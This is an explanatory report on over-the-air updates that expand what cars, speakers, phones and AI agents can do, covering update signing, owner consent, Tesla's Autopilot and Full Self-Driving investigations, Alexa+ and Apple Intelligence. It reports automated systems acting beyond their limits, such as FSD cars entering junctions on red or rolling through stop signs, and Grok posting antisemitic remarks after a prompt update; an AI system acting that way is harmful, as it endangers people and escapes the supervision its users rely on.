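# Over-the-air updates that silently expand what deployed devices and AI agents can do

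## How can an update change what a device already in use can do?

An over-the-air update changes a device's software through a network connection, without a visit to a shop. Phones, cars, speakers, household robots and coding assistants all receive them. Many updates fix faults, and some add new abilities. In October 2015, Tesla sent an update to cars it had already sold that let a Model S with the right hardware steer within its lane, change lanes when the driver tapped the turn signal, and match its speed to the traffic. Tesla had by then shipped 60,000 cars with the necessary hardware, according to its chief executive (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk*).

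Tesla used an overnight update to add Autopilot, a function that steers the car while the driver watches, to cars that previously only a person could steer. Several parties had a say in the change. Tesla picked the date, but regulators in Europe and Asia held the release back until 23 October, and Japan's government was still reviewing it after that. Owners also had a choice, because Autopilot came only with a technology package or a one-time fee of $2,500. The change wasn't secret, since Tesla presented Autopilot to the press.

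An over-the-air update can just as easily deliver a change that nobody announces or agrees to. This matters most for deployed agents, meaning devices or programs already in use that can take actions by themselves. A capability expansion is an update that lets such an agent take actions it could not take before, or act without supervision where it previously could not. In 2018, Axios' *The hidden risks of remote software updates* already described cars gaining abilities overnight, with release notes that drivers could skip. Some experts wanted a mandatory tutorial and a brief check by a dealership technician before the more advanced functions would switch on.

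### From the maker's server to the device

*IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes how an update usually reaches a device. IoT, the "internet of things", refers to connected devices such as locks, sensors and appliances, and firmware is the software that runs a device's hardware. A developer builds the new firmware and writes a manifest, a small file that lists which devices the firmware suits, where to download it and where to store it. The developer signs the manifest and puts both files on a server. The device either checks for updates at intervals or receives a message from the server. It downloads the manifest and checks the signature, then downloads the firmware, checks that too, stores it and restarts. During the restart, a small program called the bootloader checks the firmware once more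 and starts it. Makers often send a new version to a small share of devices first, which is called a staged rollout.

Remote installation is tolerable only because updates are signed. The maker keeps a private key, a secret number that produces signatures, and the device holds a matching public key that can check a signature but not create one. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) explain in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a valid signature proves who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the new behaviour is safe, or that anyone wants it. A careful signer may inspect the code first, but a harmful package can still carry a valid signature, and Cooper and colleagues list the signing of malicious code among the threats to the system.

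Moran calls an update "essentially authorized remote code execution". Remote code execution means running one's own program on somebody else's machine, and it is usually the worst thing an attacker can do. An update differs from an attack because it is authorized, but the authorization need not come from the device's owner. Moran lists nine questions a device must settle before it installs anything, including whether to trust the author, whether the file is intact, whether it suits the device, and whether it is older than the version now running. None concerns what the new software will do, though Moran says the last step may sometimes need the user's confirmation for safety reasons.

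A failed installation could make a device unusable, so many designs install the new version alongside the old one. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes phones with two sets of storage areas, slot A and slot B. The phone runs from one slot while a background program writes the new version into the other, then switches slots at the next restart. If the new version doesn't start, the bootloader goes back to the old slot. This return to earlier software is called rollback. The phone checks only whether the new system starts and runs intact, so it won't roll back a working version just because it does something the owner dislikes.

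Tesla owners cannot go back to a previous software version, according to *Software Updates*, a page of the Model S manual. Makers have a good reason to discourage rollbacks, since old versions contain security holes that attackers already know about. But an owner who regrets an update then has to wait for the maker to reverse it.

### Why updates became automatic

There is a good case for installing updates without asking. Software ships with flaws, attackers look for them, and a device stays vulnerable until it is patched. Waiting for owners to act does not work well because, as Moran points out, devices can stay in service for a long time, some are in places where sending a person costs too much, and many have no screen on which to ask for permission. Moran gives no figures for attacks, so the size of the benefit is unclear from that document, but I doubt anyone would dispute that there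 is one.

Moran expects updates to connected appliances to run without the user's involvement, while updates to computers and phones should take account of the user's preferences and consent. In practice, Android phones update more like the appliances than this division suggests. In Android's two-slot design, updates are "no longer user-initiated", and the Android Open Source Project recommends running them overnight and notes that users might not know one is in progress. Cars are starting to update this way too. Tesla's manual describes an optional setting that installs updates at 2 a.m. if the car is parked at home with more than 10% charge. Release notes on Teslascope, a site that tracks Tesla's software, show that the setting itself arrived by update.

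Repairs and new functions arrive in the same updates. Microsoft's *Feature update to Windows 11, version 25H2 by using an enablement package* describes how the new features of version 25H2 reached computers inside the monthly quality update for the previous version, 24H2, and stayed inactive until a small additional package switched them on. Microsoft kept that switch separate, but when a maker ships a security fix and a new function together and turns both on, an owner who does not want the function has to refuse the fix as well. The need for security justifies installing a patch at 2 a.m., but it does not justify switching on a new ability to act at that hour.

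### The layers at which a capability can change

Tesla's 2015 release changed the car's own software, which is how most people picture an update. A maker can also change what a device can do by making changes in several other places.

An update can change the weights of an AI model stored on the device, which are the numbers the model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Google's browser, Chrome, keeps a language model named Gemini Nano on many computers. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser looks for a new version at startup, downloads it in the background and swaps it in without a pause. Websites that use the model cannot check its version through their code, but users can find it on an internal Chrome page.

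Larger models usually run on the maker's servers, where the maker can replace them without sending anything to the device. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about such changes, reports that the model behind that name has changed versions multiple times since then. DeepSeek recorded an upgrade in its changelog, but agents that used deepseek-chat got the new model whether or not their owners read the entry.

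An update can also change a model's instructions without changing the model itself. A company can give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, that come before the user's own words. In July 2025, xAI shipped an update that reintroduced outdated instructions to its chatbot Grok, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

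A less dramatic case may be more typical. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, to limit the text between its actions to 25 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that this instruction, together with other prompt changes, made the agent worse at coding. One evaluation showed a drop of 3%, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

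Access to tools, the other programs an agent can operate, matters more for what the agent can do in the world. The news site 9to5Google reported that from 7 July 2025 Google's assistant, Gemini, could make calls and send messages on Android phones even for people who had switched off Gemini Apps Activity, the setting that keeps a record of their use. Updates can also use feature flags, which are remote switches for code already on the device. Microsoft used one in Windows that required a small download, though many flags need none.

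Finally, a maker can loosen limits on where and how fast a device operates without adding any new manoeuvres. Fortune (2017) reported that a 2017 release raised the top speed of Autosteer, the lane-steering part of Autopilot, to 80 miles per hour. According to Tesla's manual page *Autosteer*, the limit is now 85, and on residential roads the system may limit the car to 5 miles per hour above the posted speed limit.

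Changing a model or prompt on a server, widening an account's tool access, or changing a flag requires no download. Some of these changes are not strictly over-the-air updates, because the software on the device stays the same. This mostly leaves the owner worse off, because the device has no package to check or old version to restore, and the owner has no update to decline.

### Spare hardware

Software can only use the parts that a device has, and makers often install more than the first version of the software needs. GPS World's *Tesla Rolls Out Autopilot* reports that in October 2014 Tesla began building the Model S with a forward radar, a forward camera, 12 ultrasonic sensors and electrically controlled brakes. The software that used them to steer came a year later. Cars with Tesla's next set of sensors and computers, Hardware 2, also received forward collision warning and traffic-aware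 cruise control by update, in stages over several months.

An update can also add capabilities by using a device's spare computing power. Before it downloads Gemini Nano, Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and picks a larger or smaller version of the model based on the result. Two people who install the same browser can therefore end up with different capabilities, because the one with the faster machine gets the more capable model.

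The functions a device has when it is sold are a poor guide to what it may later do. Its sensors, motors and processor are a better guide, because they set limits that no update can raise. A coding assistant's limits depend more on the accounts, files and passwords it can reach. Those limits are easier to raise, since the owner can quickly connect another service.

### Capability, permission and four kinds of change

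A system's capability is what it can do with its present software and hardware, while its permission is what its owner, its settings or the law allow it to do. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from a company with its own certification scheme for robots, explains that capability belongs to the system, while permission depends on where the system works, who it works among and who oversees it. For example, being able to hand out medicine does not give a robot the authority to do so.

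Eide and Holt treat capability as fixed and permission as varying from site to site, though they recognise that robots can change after assessment. An update can change either one. Tesla's 2015 release gave cars a new capability, and regulators gave European owners permission to use it five days after Tesla said it was waiting for their approval. Gemini could already send messages for people who kept their activity record on, and Google extended that permission to people who had turned the record off. Makers can also withdraw permission. A Tesla driver who ignores the attention warnings often enough to collect three "strikeouts" loses Autosteer for a week, although the car's ability to steer hasn't changed.

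Updates also differ in how much they change:

1. A fix makes the device do what it should have done already. Anthropic's repair of a bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning is one.
2. Better performance means the same task done better, such as the smoother control and improved lane holding that Tesla promised soon after Autopilot's release.
3. A new kind of action is something the device could not do at all before, such as steering.
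4. Less human supervision means that the device does the same things with nobody watching or confirming.

An update expands a device's capabilities when it allows new actions or reduces supervision, though the line between an expansion and a performance improvement is not clear. It makes more sense to count raising Autosteer's maximum speed to 80 miles per hour as an expansion, because the car could not steer itself at that speed before the update and a crash at that speed does more damage.

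Reduced supervision is the easiest change to overlook, because nothing new appears on the screen. Autosteer, for example, flashes a light when it does not detect the driver's hands on the wheel for a while. If an update doubled that interval, the car would have no new function, but it could drive unsupervised for longer before alerting the driver.

### Told, asked, able to refuse

Abraham and Bucknall call an update "silent" when it makes changes without public disclosure, a definition that suits regulators and researchers. Owners can miss a change disclosed in a changelog, so a stricter definition suits them better. Under that definition, an update is silent if it changes behaviour without a notice that the affected people would see before it takes effect. How silent it was depends on whether the maker told the owner, asked permission, and let the owner refuse.

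Carmakers differ in how easily they let owners refuse an update. Tesla lets owners choose a time, but the update screen stays until they install, and the manual warns that refusing can make some features inaccessible. Rivian's electric pickup has a "Not Now" option that dismisses the message without changing the software, according to *Software Updates* in its guide. Chrome gave users less choice than either carmaker. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, from May 2026, confirmed that the browser had downloaded Gemini Nano without asking, and that the file came back minutes after the reporter deleted it. Google replied that it had offered the model since 2024 and had begun adding a way to turn it off in February.

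| Change | Told? | Asked? | Able to refuse? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla car, ordinary update | Yes, by an icon; the manual points to release notes after installation | Yes, unless the owner chose automatic installation | Can postpone; cannot go back | Tesla |
| Rivian car, ordinary update | Yes, with details to read first | Yes | Yes | Rivian |
| Gemini's wider access to calls and messages, 2025 | Yes, by a vague email | No | Yes, in Gemini's settings | 9to5Google, Android Authority |
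| Gemini Nano in Chrome | No prompt | No | Yes, by a setting that began rolling out in February 2026 | Engadget |
| Claude Code's default effort, March 2026 | Yes, by a message in the program | No | Yes, by changing the setting | Anthropic |

The Claude Code row describes a reduction. Anthropic shortened the agent's default reasoning time to make it faster. This is still the most instructive of the five rows because the company did a fair amount to inform users. It explained the change inside the program, then added startup notices and a visible selector when users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Most users kept the new default anyway. Some may have preferred it, but when a maker announces a change without asking users to choose, most devices end up running the maker's choice.

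## What happened when cars gained driving functions by update?

Cars are useful for studying the consequences of these updates because since 2015 Tesla has used them to add driving functions to cars it had already sold, and carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### Steering, October 2015

Tesla released Autopilot on 14 October 2015 in software version 7.0, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla’s Autopilot mode is here* (2015). Only some of the 60,000 equipped cars were in the US. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), a summary of its first Autopilot investigation, gives a US figure of 43,781 cars, which includes the Model X and cars sold with Autopilot.

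The updated car could steer, change lanes, find a parking space and park in it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Motors goes 'no hands' with autopilot software* called the steering function "no-hands cruise control", although Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

Owners chose whether to buy Autopilot, but the version 7.0 update also redesigned the instrument display of every Model S in the world, as ITS International's *Your Tesla Autopilot has arrived* (2015) noted.

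### Rolling stops, 2020 to 2022

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious system, follows a route through ordinary streets and junctions while the driver supervises. In October 2020, Tesla sent a test version to a small group of customers. Earlier Tesla software stopped at a stop sign and waited for the driver to confirm before moving on. The test version could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which US traffic law forbids.

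Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, number 22V-037, lists the conditions under which the function worked. The owner had to have it switched on in the settings, the car had to detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and every road leading into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. By January 2022, 53,822 cars had the function. Tesla met NHTSA twice that month, agreed to a recall, and removed the function with another update. Tesla knew of no related crashes or injuries.

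This case does rather well on the three questions. The owners had joined a test, and Tesla disclosed in the settings that the car's most assertive driving style might include rolling stops. But Tesla asked only the owners for consent, not pedestrians at the same junctions, and an owner's consent does not make it legal to ignore a stop sign.

Something similar may be happening with speed. For an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026), Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, who annotated video from customers' cars to train FSD. One said that labelers regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". This is one person's account, and Reuters did not see the footage. Still, drivers select the mode, so it raises the same consent problem as the stop signs.

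### Summoning a car with nobody in it

In September 2019 Tesla sent out Smart Summon, which lets owners make their car drive itself across a car park to them by holding down a button in a phone app. A reworked version followed in September 2024. In January 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.6 million cars, after one complaint and three media reports of cars that hit posts or parked vehicles. PBS still listed the investigation as open that October.

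Summon moves the car at low speeds, and the likely damage is low. But the person supervising it can be outside the car, without a brake pedal or a view through the windscreen. They stop the car by letting go of a button and rely on what they can see from across the car park. NHTSA was concerned that users had too little time to react. Owners knew about the function and consented to each trip by starting it themselves.

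### Rivian's hands-free roads, December 2025

In December 2025, a Rivian update extended hands-free steering in its second-generation R1 pickups and SUVs from about 135,000 miles of highway to, by the company's count, more than 3.5 million miles of road in the United States and Canada. The update added hardly any new manoeuvres. The driver still has to watch the road, and the road needs visible lane markings.

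Most of the added roads are not highways, and Rivian warned that in this mode the car does not stop for traffic lights or stop signs. A driver who learned to trust the system on highways, which have neither, could now use it on streets with both. Rivian announced the change, its update screen lets owners decline, and the driver has to switch the function on. But a consent screen does little to keep drivers from carrying their highway habits onto other roads.

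### The federal investigation of Full Self-Driving

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, lists 58 reports. Fourteen involved crashes, which injured 23 people across 10 incidents and killed nobody. Forty-four of the reports were owners' complaints to the agency, and the rest came from carmakers' crash reports and the media.

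Most of the reports fall into two groups. In one, the car drove into a junction against a red light. Six of these incidents ended in crashes with other vehicles, and at least some of the cars had stopped completely before setting off again. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken steps to address the problem there. In the other group, the car moved into a lane of oncoming traffic, sometimes giving the driver little notice or chance to intervene.

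Tesla classifies FSD as level 2 driver assistance, which makes the driver responsible at all times. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers can supervise a car that does something they have no reason to expect. For example, a driver stopped at a red light is probably not ready for the car to pull away.

By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In the letter, NHTSA also extended the inquiry to railway crossings. It asked for the miles driven with FSD on and off, the software version in each incident, and whether each car had FSD by purchase, subscription or free trial. It also asked Tesla to list every update that might relate to the problem and, for each one without a planned recall filing, to explain why.

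NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of Tesla's answers from 19 January to 23 February 2026, because Tesla still had 8,313 records to read by hand and could read about 300 a day. Tesla expected to process the detailed questions for ten incidents a week and to need a further extension. In early September 2026 the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA had ordered no recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). Sina was republishing a consultancy's summary, so this is not the strongest source.

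A separate NHTSA investigation, into how FSD copes with sun glare, fog and dust, has gone further. The agency opened it in October 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before a recall or closure. By March 2026 it covered nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, and Electrek reported that the agency was looking at six more. Tesla had already sent out an update meant to help with poor visibility. That update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

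Autopilot's 2023 recall involved another safety problem that Tesla tried to fix by update without settling the matter. NHTSA had found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in certain circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla sent out stronger ones, and NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether they work. Crashes have continued, though the public learns little about them. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further deadly US crashes from partly redacted federal records.

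### What the counts leave out

These numbers don't show whether FSD makes driving safer or more dangerous. That would require comparing crashes per mile driven with FSD to crashes per mile in similar cars on similar roads without it. NHTSA's crash reports provide neither rate. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained that the agency does not require companies to report how many cars they operate or how many miles those cars drive.

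The number of cars, 2.88 million, can't replace miles driven as a measure of FSD use, because many of the cars are rarely or never driven with FSD. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman divided Tesla's 6.4 billion FSD miles by the number of equipped US cars and got about 2,200 miles per car, apparently over the car's whole life.

The crash count is also incomplete. Tesla counted 830 major collisions with FSD engaged over roughly 4.4 billion miles in North America, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. NHTSA's file began with 14 crashes because the agency was collecting only one kind of failure, so dividing those 14 by billions of miles would give a misleadingly low crash rate.

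But a defect investigation doesn't need a rate. If cars keep running the red light at one junction in Maryland, something is wrong with them, no matter how well they drive elsewhere.

Even with mileage data, it can be hard to tell whether an added function made cars safer. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017, it reported that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed the steering function, in some cars by update. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* quotes this finding, which relied on mileage supplied by Tesla. Quality Control Systems Corporation's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) re-analysed the data and rejected the finding. For most of the cars, nobody had recorded the mileage at which the steering function was installed,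 so the miles driven before and after could not be reliably separated.

### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla publishes flattering collision rates. It claims "7x fewer major and minor collisions" on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (FSD) page. Electrek reported that Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. In 2025, Tesla executives were saying FSD was ten times safer.

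The Reuters investigation found that Tesla's tenfold safety figure for FSD came from comparing different kinds of crashes. Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off, but compared them with federal data on all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the figure using only airbag crashes for both groups and got about three. He did not think this showed that FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other problems. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US car 12.8, so the figure partly reflects safety improvements across the whole industry. Tesla also leaves out a crash if the driver switched FSD off more than five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for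 Reuters, 10 called it misleading marketing.

Koopman adds that a violent enough crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla. He also suggests other Teslas as a better baseline. In Tesla's highway figures from November 2025, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, and hand-driven Teslas with modern crash avoidance went about 5 million. That ratio is 1.8, far below seven, and Koopman does not trust the 1.8 either.

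Tesla has made the Tesla-to-Tesla comparison itself, in evidence for European regulators. Its *Article 39* dashboard shows a major-collision rate 40% to 69% lower with FSD than in hand-driven Teslas with crash avoidance, depending on the type of road. This is the strongest evidence in FSD's favour, and it deserves more attention than the sevenfold claim. But the comparison has a serious weakness, as Tesla acknowledges, because it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If they take over in heavy rain or at an awkward junction, those harder miles count as manual driving.

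Differences in where cars are driven can make FSD look safer. Tesla estimates that the average US driver has one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. Highways account for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of miles in hand-driven Teslas with crash avoidance. By a rough calculation, if the average driver's crash rates applied to both groups, the FSD group would have about 17% fewer crashes per mile solely because more of its miles are on highways. Tesla's dashboard removes this distortion by treating each type of road separately, but it cannot do the same for rain or darkness.

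Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, shows that a better comparison is possible. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the type of road and publishes with outside researchers. Koopman cites Waymo's result as 79% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. Such a comparison is harder for Tesla because any figure for FSD measures the car and its human supervisor together, but Tesla could let outsiders see the data.

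Former labelers told Reuters that each new version of FSD made some behaviours better and others worse. Screens in their office showed the miles between driver interventions, and one of them said the number moved "up and down like the stock market". A rate averaged over a year of updates would hide the months when the system performed worse.

### Crash avoidance for cars already on the road

There is a case for updating cars even without FSD. Fortune reported in 2017 that an update had given some Teslas forward collision warning, which alerts drivers who are about to hit the car in front. That year, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that cars with such a warning were involved in 27% fewer crashes in which they struck the vehicle ahead, and cars that also had automatic braking in 50% fewer. Cicchino studied factory-fitted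 systems on other makes, but a warning that arrives by update and uses the same kind of sensors ought to work about as well. Without the update, the owner would have had to buy another car to get it.

Tesla's European evidence also supports this, though Tesla may not have intended it to. It compares FSD with two groups of hand-driven Teslas, one with crash avoidance and one without. Dividing one result by the other shows that, on main through roads, the hand-driven cars with crash avoidance had about a third as many major collisions per mile as those without it, and on smaller roads about half as many. Some of that gap is due to age, since the cars without crash avoidance date from before 2014. Those cars also lack the cameras and radar it needs, so no update could have added it.

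Much of the safety credited to FSD therefore seems likely to come from functions that intervene for a second or two and otherwise leave the driving to the driver. Drivers don't have to supervise these functions or learn new habits to use them, so owners have far less reason to refuse them than to refuse a function that takes over the driving.

### From supervised to unsupervised

Tesla's largest planned change would let customers' cars drive unsupervised. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had put its driving computer into every car it built, whether or not the buyer wanted it, so that an update could one day add this ability.

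Updates can add driving functions even to older cars. On 20 October 2026 Tesla began sending FSD v14.3 Lite to cars with Hardware 3, an earlier generation of its driving computer. The notes in Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics* list parking, reversing and setting off from a parked position among the new abilities. Further down, they list a change to the scroll wheel, which used to set an exact speed margin and now selects a driving style. The car works out its speed from that style, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, so the driver loses some control over speed. According to the notes, FSD is already enabled, and the driver can turn it off in the settings. The same update contains security fixes.

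Software updates alone will not enable Tesla's Hardware 3 cars to drive unsupervised. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2026 that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" because it has an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor. Some owners had paid up to $10,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD). The Driven (2026) reported that Tesla would have to build small factories to refit their cars, unless the owners traded them in.

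On newer cars, FSD can already set off, drive to an address and park. The industry's automation levels describe who is responsible for the driving, as Tesla stresses to European regulators, rather than how capable the software is. An update could therefore turn driver assistance into automated driving without adding any manoeuvres, so the change may look small. Musk came close to proposing this in November 2025, when he told shareholders that Tesla would let drivers text at the wheel within a month or two. Tesla had not done so by late May 2026.

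The safety figures do not apply to unsupervised driving, because every FSD mile in them had a driver who could intervene. Former labelers described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised a pedestrian on a crossing. If the driver prevented a collision, Tesla's statistics show none. Tesla has not published the figure that matters most for unsupervised driving, which is how many collisions drivers have prevented this way.

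Tesla has missed its target dates for unsupervised driving for a decade. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) lists promises for 2018, 2020 and June 2025. In April 2026, Musk guessed "probably in the fourth quarter". In October 2026, Electrek reported that the target had moved to the second quarter of 2027, and only in the zones where Tesla runs its robotaxis. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, reports that the first customer-owned cars are due to carry paying passengers in the same quarter, though earnings and insurance are still unsettled.

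The restriction to zones makes sense because Tesla staff spent months filming and labelling the streets the robotaxi service would use in Austin, Texas, before it opened, and four former employees told Reuters that such work is impossible on a broad scale. The service has grown since. Reuters put the Austin fleet at about 50 in May 2026, and by October NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated 1,000 robotaxis in all. NHTSA had four reports and no crashes, and was then deciding whether to investigate after a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in school zones.

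None of the updates to customers' cars described here was silent, and most gave the owner a real choice. The people who ran into trouble had generally been told what the function was for, but they had not been told that the car might start moving again at a red light, because Tesla had not intended it to do that.

| Change | Cars | Told? | Asked? | Able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, October 2015 | Up to 60,000 | Yes, publicly | Yes, as a paid option | Yes |
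| Rolling stops, 2020–2022 | 53,822 | Yes, in the test version's settings | Yes, by a setting | Yes |
| Summon, 2019 and 2024 | About 2.6 million in the US investigation | Yes | Yes, the owner starts each trip | Yes, by not using it |
| Rivian hands-free driving, December 2025 | Second-generation R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FSD v14.3 Lite, October 2026 | Teslas with Hardware 3 and FSD | Yes, in release notes | Not separately for the new functions | Can turn FSD off; cannot restore the old version |

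## What happened when home devices, phones and computers gained AI agents by update?

The public learns about AI agents added by update to speakers, phones and computers mostly from the makers' own notices and owners' published complaints, because nobody has to report mistakes such as a speaker ordering the wrong meal.

Owners' complaints don't reliably show what the devices can now do. Most complaints about AI added by update concern changed answers, new uses of data or lost storage space. Few concern new actions, such as placing an order or changing a password, even though a bad order costs money, which is usually worse than the few seconds lost to a bad answer.

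### Alexa+ on speakers already in the home

In early 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant built on large language models. In January 2026, it began switching Echo speakers to Alexa+ for members of Prime, its paid subscription.

The older Alexa played music, set timers, controlled lights and bought things from Amazon. Owners could also add small programs called skills to order a pizza or call a car. Amazon says Alexa+ can order takeaway, reserve restaurant tables, book rides, schedule home repairs, and add dates to the family calendar from a school timetable that a customer emails to it. The older Alexa could already do some of this. The bigger change is that an owner can describe a result in ordinary words and leave the steps to the assistant, which Amazon says can work across tens of thousands of services.

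Amazon emailed owners about the upgrade to Alexa+. In the email, quoted in Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices*, Amazon promised that the upgrade "won't require any action from you" and that saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+" would bring the old version back. Owners could not decline in advance, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*. Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, reported that users were caught off guard when a new voice replaced the familiar one. Some may have been surprised because the email goes to the account holder, while partners, children and guests use the same speaker.

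Switching back from Alexa+ does not fully restore the speaker's earlier behavior. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* says that the device returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode on, which keeps the speaker listening briefly after it answers so the user can make another request without repeating the wake word. Owners who don't want this have to turn it off separately. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) also mentions a user who claimed to have been "flooded with ads" after switching back, though one complaint cannot show that the switch caused the ads.

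Amazon presented Alexa+ as a free benefit for Prime members that costs everyone else $19.99 a month. That explains why it offered the upgrade, but not why it didn't ask customers first. Asking is clearly practical, since Amazon already requires some customers to opt in. According to Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, people who join Prime through Alexa get the new assistant automatically, while people who join through other Amazon services have to activate it themselves.

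The complaints TechRadar collected were about slow responses, advertisements, the new voices and losing a feature that read Kindle books aloud. One user objected to the lack of consent itself. None of the users it quoted described an unwanted order or booking, perhaps because these were rare or because few people had yet tried to buy anything this way.

### Apple Intelligence comes back on

Apple Intelligence is a group of AI features that rewrite text, summarise messages and make pictures, among other things. At first, users had to switch it on, and one switch turned all of it off. On 14 September 2026 Apple released iOS 27, the yearly update for iPhones. A day later a security researcher reported that the main switch was gone, and that features people had turned off were on again after the update.

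Mac owners described much the same thing, and the developer Michael Tsai collected their reports on his blog. *I Said No and Apple Said Yes* (Tsai, 2026) quotes David Bushell, who had turned off "Apple Intelligence & Siri" and found the features enabled after upgrading to macOS 27. Bushell also claimed that a reporting function sent personal data to Apple every 15 minutes. Tsai acknowledged in a correction that this was wrong. The function keeps a record, which the user can read, of what the computer has already sent. The correction does not affect the complaint about the missing switch.

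MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026) reported that the system downloads a model of several gigabytes the next time the Mac goes online, and that users can no longer prevent this. In March 2025, MacRumors' *PSA* (2025) had already warned that iOS 18.3.2, a minor update, turned Apple Intelligence back on for people who had switched it off.

How much this matters depends on which features came back. The same release contained Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's assistant that can take actions. According to Apple (2026), it can search a user's messages, emails and photos, read what is on the screen, draft an email, edit and share a set of photos, or add a recipe to a notes app. A user can also point the camera at a restaurant bill and split it with friends through Apple's payment service. The most consequential addition may be in the password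 app. BGR's *All Apple Intelligence Features Coming In iOS 27* reports that the AI can log in to an account whose password has leaked, change the password and save the new one. That would fix a problem many people ignore for years, but a mistake could lock the owner out.

However, updating an iPhone did not by itself give an AI agent access to the owner's apps. TechRadar's *Got iOS 27 but can't find the new Siri* reported that Siri AI had a waitlist, and the settings also offered "Siri Classic". So the features that returned against people's wishes were probably mostly the ones that write and summarise.

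Apple let users refuse the AI features, but it scattered the controls. On the iPhone, the researcher found a control for writing assistance in Screen Time, which many people know as parental controls. To use it, the user first has to switch on a set of restrictions that is off by default. Shanklin (2026), in *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features*, is more favourable, telling readers that they have "a lot of control". Both descriptions can be true, because many small switches give a patient user plenty of control and most other users very little.

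Employers have better tools than private owners for controlling these features. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple product manager replied that organisations can manage or turn off individual features, though they cannot limit Apple Intelligence to the parts that run on the device. In October an independent developer, Om Lahore, released a program that gives private owners some of this control. According to *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026), the program installs a configuration profile, the kind of file companies use to manage staff computers. The profile applies Apple's own restrictions and forces the remaining settings off. The program then deletes the models and redirects any new download to an address on the same computer, where it fails. The owner can undo all of these changes. Lahore could build this because Apple had already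 written many of the off switches but left them out of the ordinary settings.

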